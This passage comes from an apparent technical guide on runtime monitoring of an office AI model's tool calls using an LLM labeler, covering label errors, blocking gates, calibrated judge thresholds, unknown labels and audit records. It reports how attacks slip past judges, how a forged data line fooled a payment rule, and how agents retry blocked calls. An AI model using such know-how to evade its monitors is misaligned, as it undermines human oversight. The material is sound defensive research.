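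Suppose the assistant also sends a message to the bookkeeper, whom the labeler calls an outsider half the time. If the assistant sends it after the read, the verdict is "violated" in 59% of relabelings, and two relabelings agree with probability 0.52, little better than a coin toss. If the assistant sends it before the read, the label can't affect Rule A, so the share of "violated" verdicts is again 18% and agreement is 0.70.

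Average repeat agreement over the 21 labels is 0.96 in both cases, so the operator can't use it to tell which session has the unreliable verdict. Repeat agreement on the pivotal labels would be more informative. The operator has to calculate it separately for each rule, because a label that can't affect Rule A may still decide the verdict on Rule B under the linked definitions in section 2.

If the system uses the shortcut in section 6 and stops labeling for Rule A after the first "outsider", the operator can't tell whether the violation depends on one label or several. The operator has to fill in the missing labels before looking for pivotal ones.

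Ideally, no single wrong label could change a rule's verdict. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, study which rules are immune to various kinds of damage to the record of a run. One kind of damage, corruption, replaces the set of propositions true at one step with another set.

For finished sessions, any useful rule gives some verdicts that would change if the labels at a single step changed. Changing the labels one step at a time can turn any labeled session into any other of the same length, so if no single change ever altered the verdict, all sessions of that length would have the same one. The operator can therefore check only whether a changed label would alter the verdict on a particular session, not whether the rule is safe in general.

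### How G, F and O respond to a changed label

The three operators from section 1 differ in which mistakes change the result. Let *p* be any proposition that the model labels. The table shows the result for a whole session, except for O. For O, it shows the result at step *i*, which depends only on the labels up to that step.

| Formula | *p* true at no step | *p* true at one step | *p* true at two or more steps |
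|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬*p* | satisfied; every label is pivotal | violated; only that label is pivotal | violated; no label is pivotal |
| F *p* | violated; every label is pivotal | satisfied; only that label is pivotal | satisfied; no label is pivotal |
| O *p*, at step *i* | false; every label up to *i* is pivotal | true; only that label is pivotal | true; no label is pivotal |

G ¬*p* and F *p* have the same pivotal labels because each is the negation of the other. But wrongly labeling *p* true makes G ¬*p* raise a false alarm, whereas it makes F *p* pass a session in which the agent never did what it was supposed to do. A long session gives the labeler more chances to make either mistake.

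When a rule combines operators, the positions of the true labels can matter as much as their number. The rule G(search → F cite) requires that a citation eventually follow every search. It is satisfied if the agent cites something at or after the last search, and earlier citations make no difference. If an agent makes ten searches and then cites a source once, the verdict on all ten depends on whether the labeler recognizes that one citation.

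O has the same weakness in the other direction, since one early label can settle what happens much later. In the office example, code determines `confirmed` from the call log, but many users give permission in conversation. Kekatos and colleagues looked for such permission in 1,980 recorded sessions from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks whose policy requires the agent to get confirmation before it changes anything. None of the 26 tools was for approvals, but in 52.5% of the sessions the user gave explicit permission in a message before the change.

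Checking Rule B on such sessions would probably require a model to label `confirmed`. A single wrong `confirmed` would satisfy Rule B for the rest of the session, so later `irreversible` labels could not affect the verdict. The τ-bench sessions contain about seven user messages on average. If all seven came before the first deletion, and the labeler had an independent 0.01 probability of wrongly finding permission in each, Rule B would be wrongly satisfied before that deletion in about 7% of relabelings.

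### Why a final verdict can't be withdrawn

When the monitor declares a violation final, it accepts the existing labels as correct. If the labeler wrongly labels a colleague as an outsider at step 8, correct labels from step 9 onward can't reverse the verdict.

Relabeling step 8 doesn't change the running monitor's verdict either. The monitor stores its current state but not the labels that led to it, and it can't leave the "violated" state. The operator has to restart it from step 1 with the corrected labels, which gives a verdict on a different labeled trace. The earlier verdict is still what the monitor reported at the time, and any call it blocked stays blocked.

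"Satisfied" is just as final for Rule B, and correcting an invented confirmation later won't bring back a deleted folder.

The operator could place more confidence in violations that are final and would remain final if any one of the model's labels changed. Ferguson and colleagues' logic can express this kind of condition. One of its logical operators covers what the steps so far determine, whatever happens next, and others cover possible damage to the record. They prove that the two kinds can be applied in either order. With Rule A, two messages labeled "outsider" after the read would meet the condition. This would be a sensible standard for an audit, but a system that waited for a second "outsider" before blocking would let the first message go out.

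For live blocking, a better precaution is to query the labeler again just before the monitor would enter a final state. Suppose the system queries the labeler once about each of the 20 internal messages. If the answer is "outsider", it repeats the query twice and keeps that label only if at least one of the new answers is also "outsider". With independent errors, the share of "violated" verdicts falls from 18% to 0.4%, and the session needs 0.4 extra queries on average. If the labeler recognizes a real outsider with probability 0.9, the miss rate rises slightly, from 10% to 10.9%.

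### Sessions labeled by two versions

A session can end up with labels from two versions of the labeler. The provider might switch an alias to a new model during the session, or the operator might use a new version to fill in labels that the old one never supplied. Each label may be reasonable, but together they can produce a verdict that neither version's labels would have produced alone.

Suppose after reading the salary list, the assistant writes to the bookkeeper and later to a contractor, and the provider changes the model in between.

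| Message after the read | Old version | New version | Mixed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the bookkeeper, before the switch | not outsider | outsider | not outsider |
| To the contractor, after the switch | outsider | not outsider | not outsider |
| Verdict on Rule A | violated | violated | satisfied |

Both versions find a violation, but the mixed trace contains none. Under Rule A, a mixed trace can't contain a violation that neither version finds, as long as code determines `read_conf`. Every "outsider" in a mixed trace comes from one of the versions, and that version would have found the same violation by itself.

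If a model also decides which files are confidential, a mixed trace can produce a false alarm too. The old version might label a project plan confidential and the contractor an insider, while the new version labels the plan harmless and the contractor an outsider. If the assistant read the plan and then wrote to the contractor, neither version alone would report a violation. But if the switch came between those two calls, the mixed trace would contain a confidential read followed by a message to an outsider.

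When a trace mixes labels from the old and new versions of the labeler, neither version's repeat agreement describes it. For an audit, the operator should label the whole session with one version and keep the live verdict separately as a record of what the monitor reported. To avoid more mixed traces when introducing a new version, the operator can let sessions already in progress finish with the old one.

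### What happens after a blocked call

Relabeling assumes that the agent would have made the same calls whatever the labels were. This is true of a session checked only after it ended, but not of a system that uses labels to intervene while the agent is working.

MENTOR responds to a blocked call by suggesting another one. Labels can affect the agent even when the system blocks nothing. If the agent still has duties to complete, the system adds a reminder to the result of a permitted call. Anand and colleagues also built a version that changes the agent's next-token probabilities to make a recommended tool more likely, and increasingly so with each step in which the agent doesn't call it.

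Suppose the labeler called the bookkeeper an outsider in the five-call session, and the system blocked the email. The assistant might then have asked the user for advice or sent the salaries to a colleague to pass on. A year later, the operator relabels the session, and the labeler calls the bookkeeper a colleague. The verdict on the old calls might now be "satisfied". But the bookkeeper never received the email, and the assistant made its later calls in response to a block that wouldn't have happened under the new label. Relabeling can identify the first point at which the system would have acted differently, but not what would have happened after that.

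The operator also has to decide whether the trace includes blocked calls. Ray counts only calls that take effect, so a blocked call does not change the monitor's state. Under that convention, the session with the blocked email could satisfy Rule A, while an audit of every call the agent proposed would report a violation.

Blocking also gives the labeler more chances to make a mistake, because an agent may try again. Anand and colleagues found that agents without guidance often kept repeating blocked calls. If the labeler recognizes a real outsider with probability 0.9 on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of five attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Reusing the first label for the same recipient would prevent this if the first label was right.

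Ray proves that recordings made without blocking can't, in general, show how well blocking would work. The proof compares two systems in which an agent proposes two calls. In both, the first call may break the rule, and if nobody blocks it, the second call is harmless. If the first call is blocked, the agent in one system behaves safely, while the agent in the other may propose a new violation. Recordings made without blocking look the same for both systems, so nobody can tell from them which agent would need a second block.

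This limits what replay can show about prevention. Kekatos and colleagues found that a rule fired before the final harmful call in 1,012 of 1,931 successful attacks (52.4%). They call these warnings preventive because a block at that point would have come in time. They leave to future work whether it would have stopped the attack, which depends on what the agent would have done after the block.

Ray tested the effect of blocking by running a small agent on 389 task-attack pairs, with and without a judge model that could block calls. With a judge that blocked often, 34 attacks succeeded only without blocking and 5 succeeded only with it. With a more permissive judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with blocking as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behavior.

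The 22 attacks are weaker evidence than they seem, because ordinary variation between runs could explain some of them. In an earlier run of the same 389 combinations without blocking, 45 attacks succeeded, compared with 38 in this one. The model ran at temperature 0 both times, yet at least seven outcomes changed. Comparing two runs without blocking, attack by attack, would show how many differences to expect by chance.

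A single rerun is therefore not enough to compare two labelers in a live system. The operator should run the agent several times on each task with each labeler and report how often each verdict occurs.

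## What can be guaranteed and what must be recorded

The office assistant's operator can estimate frequencies from repeated runs. A manager may want something stronger, such as a proof that the assistant will never send the salary list to an outsider. Proofs about monitors exist, but they assume the labels are correct, so the operator also needs a record for checking the labels later.

### What a proof about the monitor covers

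VeriMon, one of the monitors that Kekatos and colleagues used to replay attacks, has a core with a computer-checked proof of correctness. The proof covers only the step from labeled events to a verdict. The study used keyword matching for the labeling, which agreed with the researchers' own classification for only 47 of 54 tool names. The proof holds even when labels are wrong, so it does not rule out errors like the seven misclassified tools.

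Li and colleagues prove that SpecGuard raises an alarm exactly when the sequence of labels matches a forbidden pattern, and that live checking and a later audit of the same conversation give the same result. They state that neither proof assumes error-free labels.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray works out which rules a gate could enforce if its labels were correct. A gate is a program that receives each proposed call before it runs and allows or blocks it. It enforces a rule if it prevents every violation from taking effect and leaves sessions that follow the rule unchanged. A gate that blocked every call would meet only the first condition.

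Ray assumes that the gate receives correct truth values for a fixed list of propositions. Under that assumption, a deterministic gate can enforce a rule that at least one session satisfies exactly when two conditions hold:

- Every violation becomes final at some particular call, so nothing later can repair it. Logicians call such a rule a safety property.
- The gate has enough memory to recognize that call.

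Rules A and B meet both conditions, since each needs a monitor with only three states. Ray's gates can also store values and keep counts, so they can enforce a limit on how much the assistant pays each recipient per day.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. Before each call, the gate computes the state that the monitor would enter next, and blocks the call if that state is "violated". The other direction shows why the first condition is necessary. Suppose a rule requires a confirmation at some point after every payment. The gate has to allow the payment, because the confirmation may still come. If it never comes, the session has broken the rule, and it is too late to block the payment. Elkoussy and Perez check rules of this kind on the finished trace. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. Holding emails for a few seconds,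 as in section 6, gives the operator a little of that ability.

Consistency alone doesn't satisfy Ray's assumption, because the labels must also be correct. Consistent answers define a different proposition, "the labeler classifies this call as a message to an outsider". The theorem applies to that proposition, so after a confidential read, the gate will block every call the labeler classifies this way. But if the labeler always answers "no", the gate enforces this rule without ever blocking anything, and a stranger can receive the salary list.

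### What remains when the labeler can be wrong

Ray's guarantees become statistical when the judge can make mistakes. A gate that blocks calls above a threshold score can miss fewer violations only by blocking more harmless calls. For any given miss rate, there is a minimum false-alarm rate that no further processing of the same scores can reduce. To lower that rate, the operator needs a better judge or more context.

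Ray tested how well 23 models separate violations from permitted requests. Each model rated the risk of 132 instructions from AgentDojo (97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals) on a scale from 0 to 100. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted request, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, so even the best model got the order wrong in about one pair in seven.

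These figures may understate what a labeler can do with the full session. The models received only the instruction, without the tool call or what came before it, and some attackers' goals look harmless to a reader who doesn't know who wrote them. Ray therefore ran a second test on 123 pairs. The two versions in each pair had the same call and text, and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the other 108.

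#### Choosing a threshold with a known miss rate

Conformal calibration is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate at or below a target δ. The operator collects *n* real violations and has the judge score them. The threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)δ rounded down, and the gate blocks every call that scores at or above it. If the next violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when ranked with theirs. The probability that it falls below the threshold is then at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is no more than δ. If *k* is 0, no score can serve as the threshold, and the gate has to block every call.

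That happened to all 23 judges at a target of 5%. Each calibration used half of the 35 violations, so *n* was 17 or 18 and (*n* + 1) × 0.05 was less than 1. Even a perfect judge would have failed, because this target needs at least 19 examples.

At a target of 10%, *k* was 1, so the threshold was the lowest score of any violation in the half, and one harmless-looking attack was enough to lower it. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the gate missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the permitted items. Ray also used a set of 60 written-out tool calls, on which the judges separated violations from permitted calls much better. On that set, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same target missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of permitted calls. The share of permitted items blocked at a given miss rate depends heavily on the material, so the operator would have to measure it on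 the office's own messages.

A risk target for a whole session requires far more data than one for a single message. To keep the risk below 5% over 20 messages, Ray's method divides the target by 20, which gives 0.25% per message and requires at least 399 examples of violations. An office where leaks are rare could take years to collect that many. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids the division but requires the old sessions as a whole to resemble the new ones.

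The guarantee also has limits that more data won't remove:

- The examples and the new violations must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new kind of recipient can break this condition, and a new model version needs a new calibration because its scores may differ.
- The bound is an average over possible calibration samples and future calls. The gate could meet it and still miss every email to one particular contractor.
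- Someone has to label the examples correctly. If people disagree about who is an outsider, the calibrated miss rate applies only to the definition used by whoever labeled them.

Text inside a tool call can also influence the labeler that reads it, so a threshold calibrated on ordinary violations gives no guarantee against text written to do so.

Some labelers provide no score to calibrate. Ray also tested Llama Guard 3 8B, which answers only "safe" or "unsafe". It missed 46% of the AgentDojo violations and flagged 10% of the permitted items. An operator who wanted a different balance would have no threshold to adjust.

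### Rule B with an unknown label

If a labeler may answer "unknown", the monitor must be able to handle that answer. *Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs* (Basin et al., 2012) presents a rule language for logs that have gaps or contradict each other. Statements in this language can be true, false or unknown.

Suppose the assistant overwrites a file, and the labeler can't determine whether a backup exists. The label for `irreversible` at that step is unknown. The monitor can try both true and false to find the verdict on Rule B.

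| Session | If the overwrite is irreversible | If it is reversible | Verdict on Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user confirms, then the assistant overwrites the file | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| The assistant overwrites the file, then the user confirms | violated | satisfied | unknown |
| The assistant overwrites the file, then permanently deletes a folder, with no confirmation | violated | violated | violated |

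Only the second session needs more information. Its verdict differs from "not yet decided" because no later call can settle it, so someone has to find out whether there was a backup.

A program can do this without checking every combination of unknown labels by keeping a set of possible monitor states. In the second session, the set contains the starting state and "violated" after the overwrite, then "satisfied" and "violated" after the user confirms. The verdict is known whenever every state in the set gives the same verdict.

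A simpler method computes a truth value for each part of the rule and combines the parts, but it sometimes returns "unknown" unnecessarily. Suppose every email must either go to an outsider and carry a disclaimer, or go to a colleague and carry an internal stamp. An email with both the disclaimer and the stamp follows the rule whoever receives it. But if the recipient's status is unknown, each half of the rule is unknown, so the method returns "unknown" for the whole rule.

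#### Conflicting labels

Two labelers, or two versions of the same labeler, may give opposite labels for the same call. The philosopher Nuel Belnap's 1977 logic has four values: true, false, no information, and conflicting information. The last two have the same effect under Rule B, since in both cases the action could be reversible or irreversible. But when information is missing, someone has to find it, whereas a conflict requires finding out whether one labeler made a mistake or the definition is vague. A majority vote would settle the conflict but hide it from anyone who reads only the final label.

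Unreadable answers need a value too. Ray's software gave them a risk score of 0.5, which would block the call at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, and Ray used both thresholds in live tests. An explicit "unknown" would let the operator decide how to handle unreadable answers instead of leaving that to a threshold chosen for other reasons.

### What it costs to ask a person

Asking a person to resolve every unknown label takes time. In section 6, a session of 100 calls needed up to 69 labels from the model. If each of those 69 labels independently has a 1% chance of being unknown, about half of such sessions will contain at least one unknown label. With 200 such sessions a day, people would have to answer about 138 questions, which would take more than four and a half hours at two minutes each. In a live session, the assistant would also have to wait for every answer.

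As in section 6, the operator can ask only when the answer could change the verdict, and can reuse one answer about the bookkeeper for the rest of the day.

Reviewing alarms can take even more time than reviewing unknown labels. Kekatos and colleagues' rules have a false-alarm rate of 29.3%, which they consider acceptable for sorting cases for human review but not for blocking calls. At that rate, 200 harmless sessions a day would produce about 59 false alarms.

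A person's answer can also be wrong. Ray's theorem covers human review only if the person always returns a safe decision. Someone who answers 138 similar questions a day may start approving them by habit. The operator could check for this by occasionally including a question with a known answer.

### What the record should contain

For each label, the operator should store enough for a reviewer to see what the labeler received, what it answered, and how the answer affected the verdict.

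| Item | What a reviewer can use it for |
|---|---|
| Exact input, including the call and that day's register | to distinguish a missing fact from a misjudgment |
| Text of the proposition | to see which definition applied |
| Model snapshot | to query the same model again, if it still exists |
| Settings, such as temperature and number of votes | to repeat the query in the same way |
| Raw answer, before any code reads it | to find refusals and errors in reading the answer |
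| Label, including "unknown" and "not asked" | to replay the rule |
| Version of the rule | to run the right monitor |
| Monitor state before and after the step | to find the step that decided the verdict |

Any explanation the labeler writes belongs in the raw answer. It may help a reviewer notice that the labeler misread a name, although it doesn't prove how the model chose the label. If a person settled an unknown label, the record should also include who decided and what information they had.

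Li and colleagues' SpecGuard produces a record of this kind, called a witness, for every alarm. A witness identifies the rule, the turns that matched it, the propositions that were true at those turns, and the text behind each one. It also contains a fingerprint of the rule and a digest of the labeled trace. These are short codes computed from the data, and they would almost certainly differ if the rule or the labels were later changed. Before SpecGuard reports an alarm, a checking program replays the match and rejects any witness it can't reproduce.

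This was tested on 5,000 randomly generated traces. Alarms occurred on 995 of them, with 1,652 witnesses in total, all of which passed the replay. The traces consisted of propositions, so the test covered the path from labels to alarm but not the labeling of real text.

The office assistant would need to store more than SpecGuard does. SpecGuard's 52 text matchers are deterministic, so anyone with the same text and software can reproduce the labels. A language model may later give a different answer or be unavailable, so the assistant would need to store the raw answer, which would then be the only evidence of what the model returned. SpecGuard's digest covers only the propositions, so the operator should compute a second digest of the labeler's exact input. Digests are useful only if the people who can edit the record can't also replace the digests.

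Witnesses exist only for alarms. When Rule A is satisfied, the verdict depends on every `to_outsider` label after the confidential read, so the operator has to keep all of them.

#### Facts about the call

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event:

- the time, the session and the actor;
- the tool, the action, the object and the recipient;
- the source of the data and how far it can be trusted;
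- an identifier for any approval;
- the state before and after the event.

A check of three sets of recorded agent sessions (AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge) found no real timestamps or structured states. Explicit approvals appeared in at most 1.2% of the records. An operator who needs these facts for labeling has to record them when the call happens.

The source field matters because text in a trace can look more reliable than it is. One of the researchers' rules flags payments to a recipient who hasn't appeared earlier in structured account data. They added one line, formatted like such data, that named the attacker's account. This made the recipient look familiar in 94% of the 403 sessions that the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule to treat a recipient as familiar only if it appeared in the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. The added line no longer worked in any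 of those sessions, and the rule still flagged as many attacks and harmless sessions as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get around the new rule.

### How long to keep it

The labeler's exact input is the most useful part of the record and the most sensitive. A labeler that checks an email after the assistant has read the salary list may receive the salaries, and storing its input creates another copy of them. Privacy law may limit how long the company can keep that copy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, allows a company to keep identifiable personal data only as long as necessary for the purpose for which it processes the data.

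In the example from section 6, most of each question consists of definitions and the register. If the operator stores these once and refers to them by version, the record of a session shrinks from 900,000 tokens to about 181,000, and there are fewer copies of the register to protect.

Removing names from the stored input protects people but changes what a later labeler would read. If the operator stores only a digest of an email, they can check whether a copy produced later matches the original, but they can't recover the email from the digest. A digest of an email address offers little privacy, because anyone can compute the digests of likely addresses and compare them with the stored one.

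A reasonable compromise is to keep full inputs, encrypted and with limited access, for as long as someone might dispute the verdict. After that, the operator can delete them and keep the labels, versions and digests. Replay would still work, but nobody could relabel the inputs or check whether a label had been correct. The operator may have good reason to keep full inputs longer for violations, blocked calls and a random sample of other sessions.

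### The objection that a stored label preserves a mistake

Once a wrong label is in the record, every replay reproduces the wrong verdict. The digests and version numbers may make that verdict look more reliable than it is. SpecGuard flagged about 175 of the 1,634 English conversations (10.7%) that had no violation according to the SafeDialBench benchmark. By design, each of those alarms comes with a witness that passes the replay.

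Without a record, the labeler would have made the same mistakes, and nobody could have found where they happened. Suppose the bookkeeper complains that the salary list never arrived. The record shows that the monitor entered "violated" at step 2 because `to_outsider` was true. According to the raw answer, it was true because she isn't on the register, and the stored register confirms that she isn't. The labeler applied the definition correctly, and the mistake is in the register. After correcting it, the operator can search for other sessions with her address and replay them with corrected labels. The old label should stay in the record next to the correction, because it explains why the system blocked the email.

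This reply is convincing for blocked calls and alarms, which give someone a reason to open the record, but it is weaker for missed violations. If the labeler classifies a stranger as a colleague, Rule A is satisfied, no alarm follows, and the stranger is unlikely to complain. Someone could still find the mistake in the record, but they would have to look for it without being prompted.

The operator therefore has to check a random sample of the "not outsider" labels. As in section 4, a sample of 300 would usually include at least one error if 1% of the labels were wrong. The sample should come from messages sent after a confidential read, since a missed outsider could hide a violation of Rule A only in those messages.
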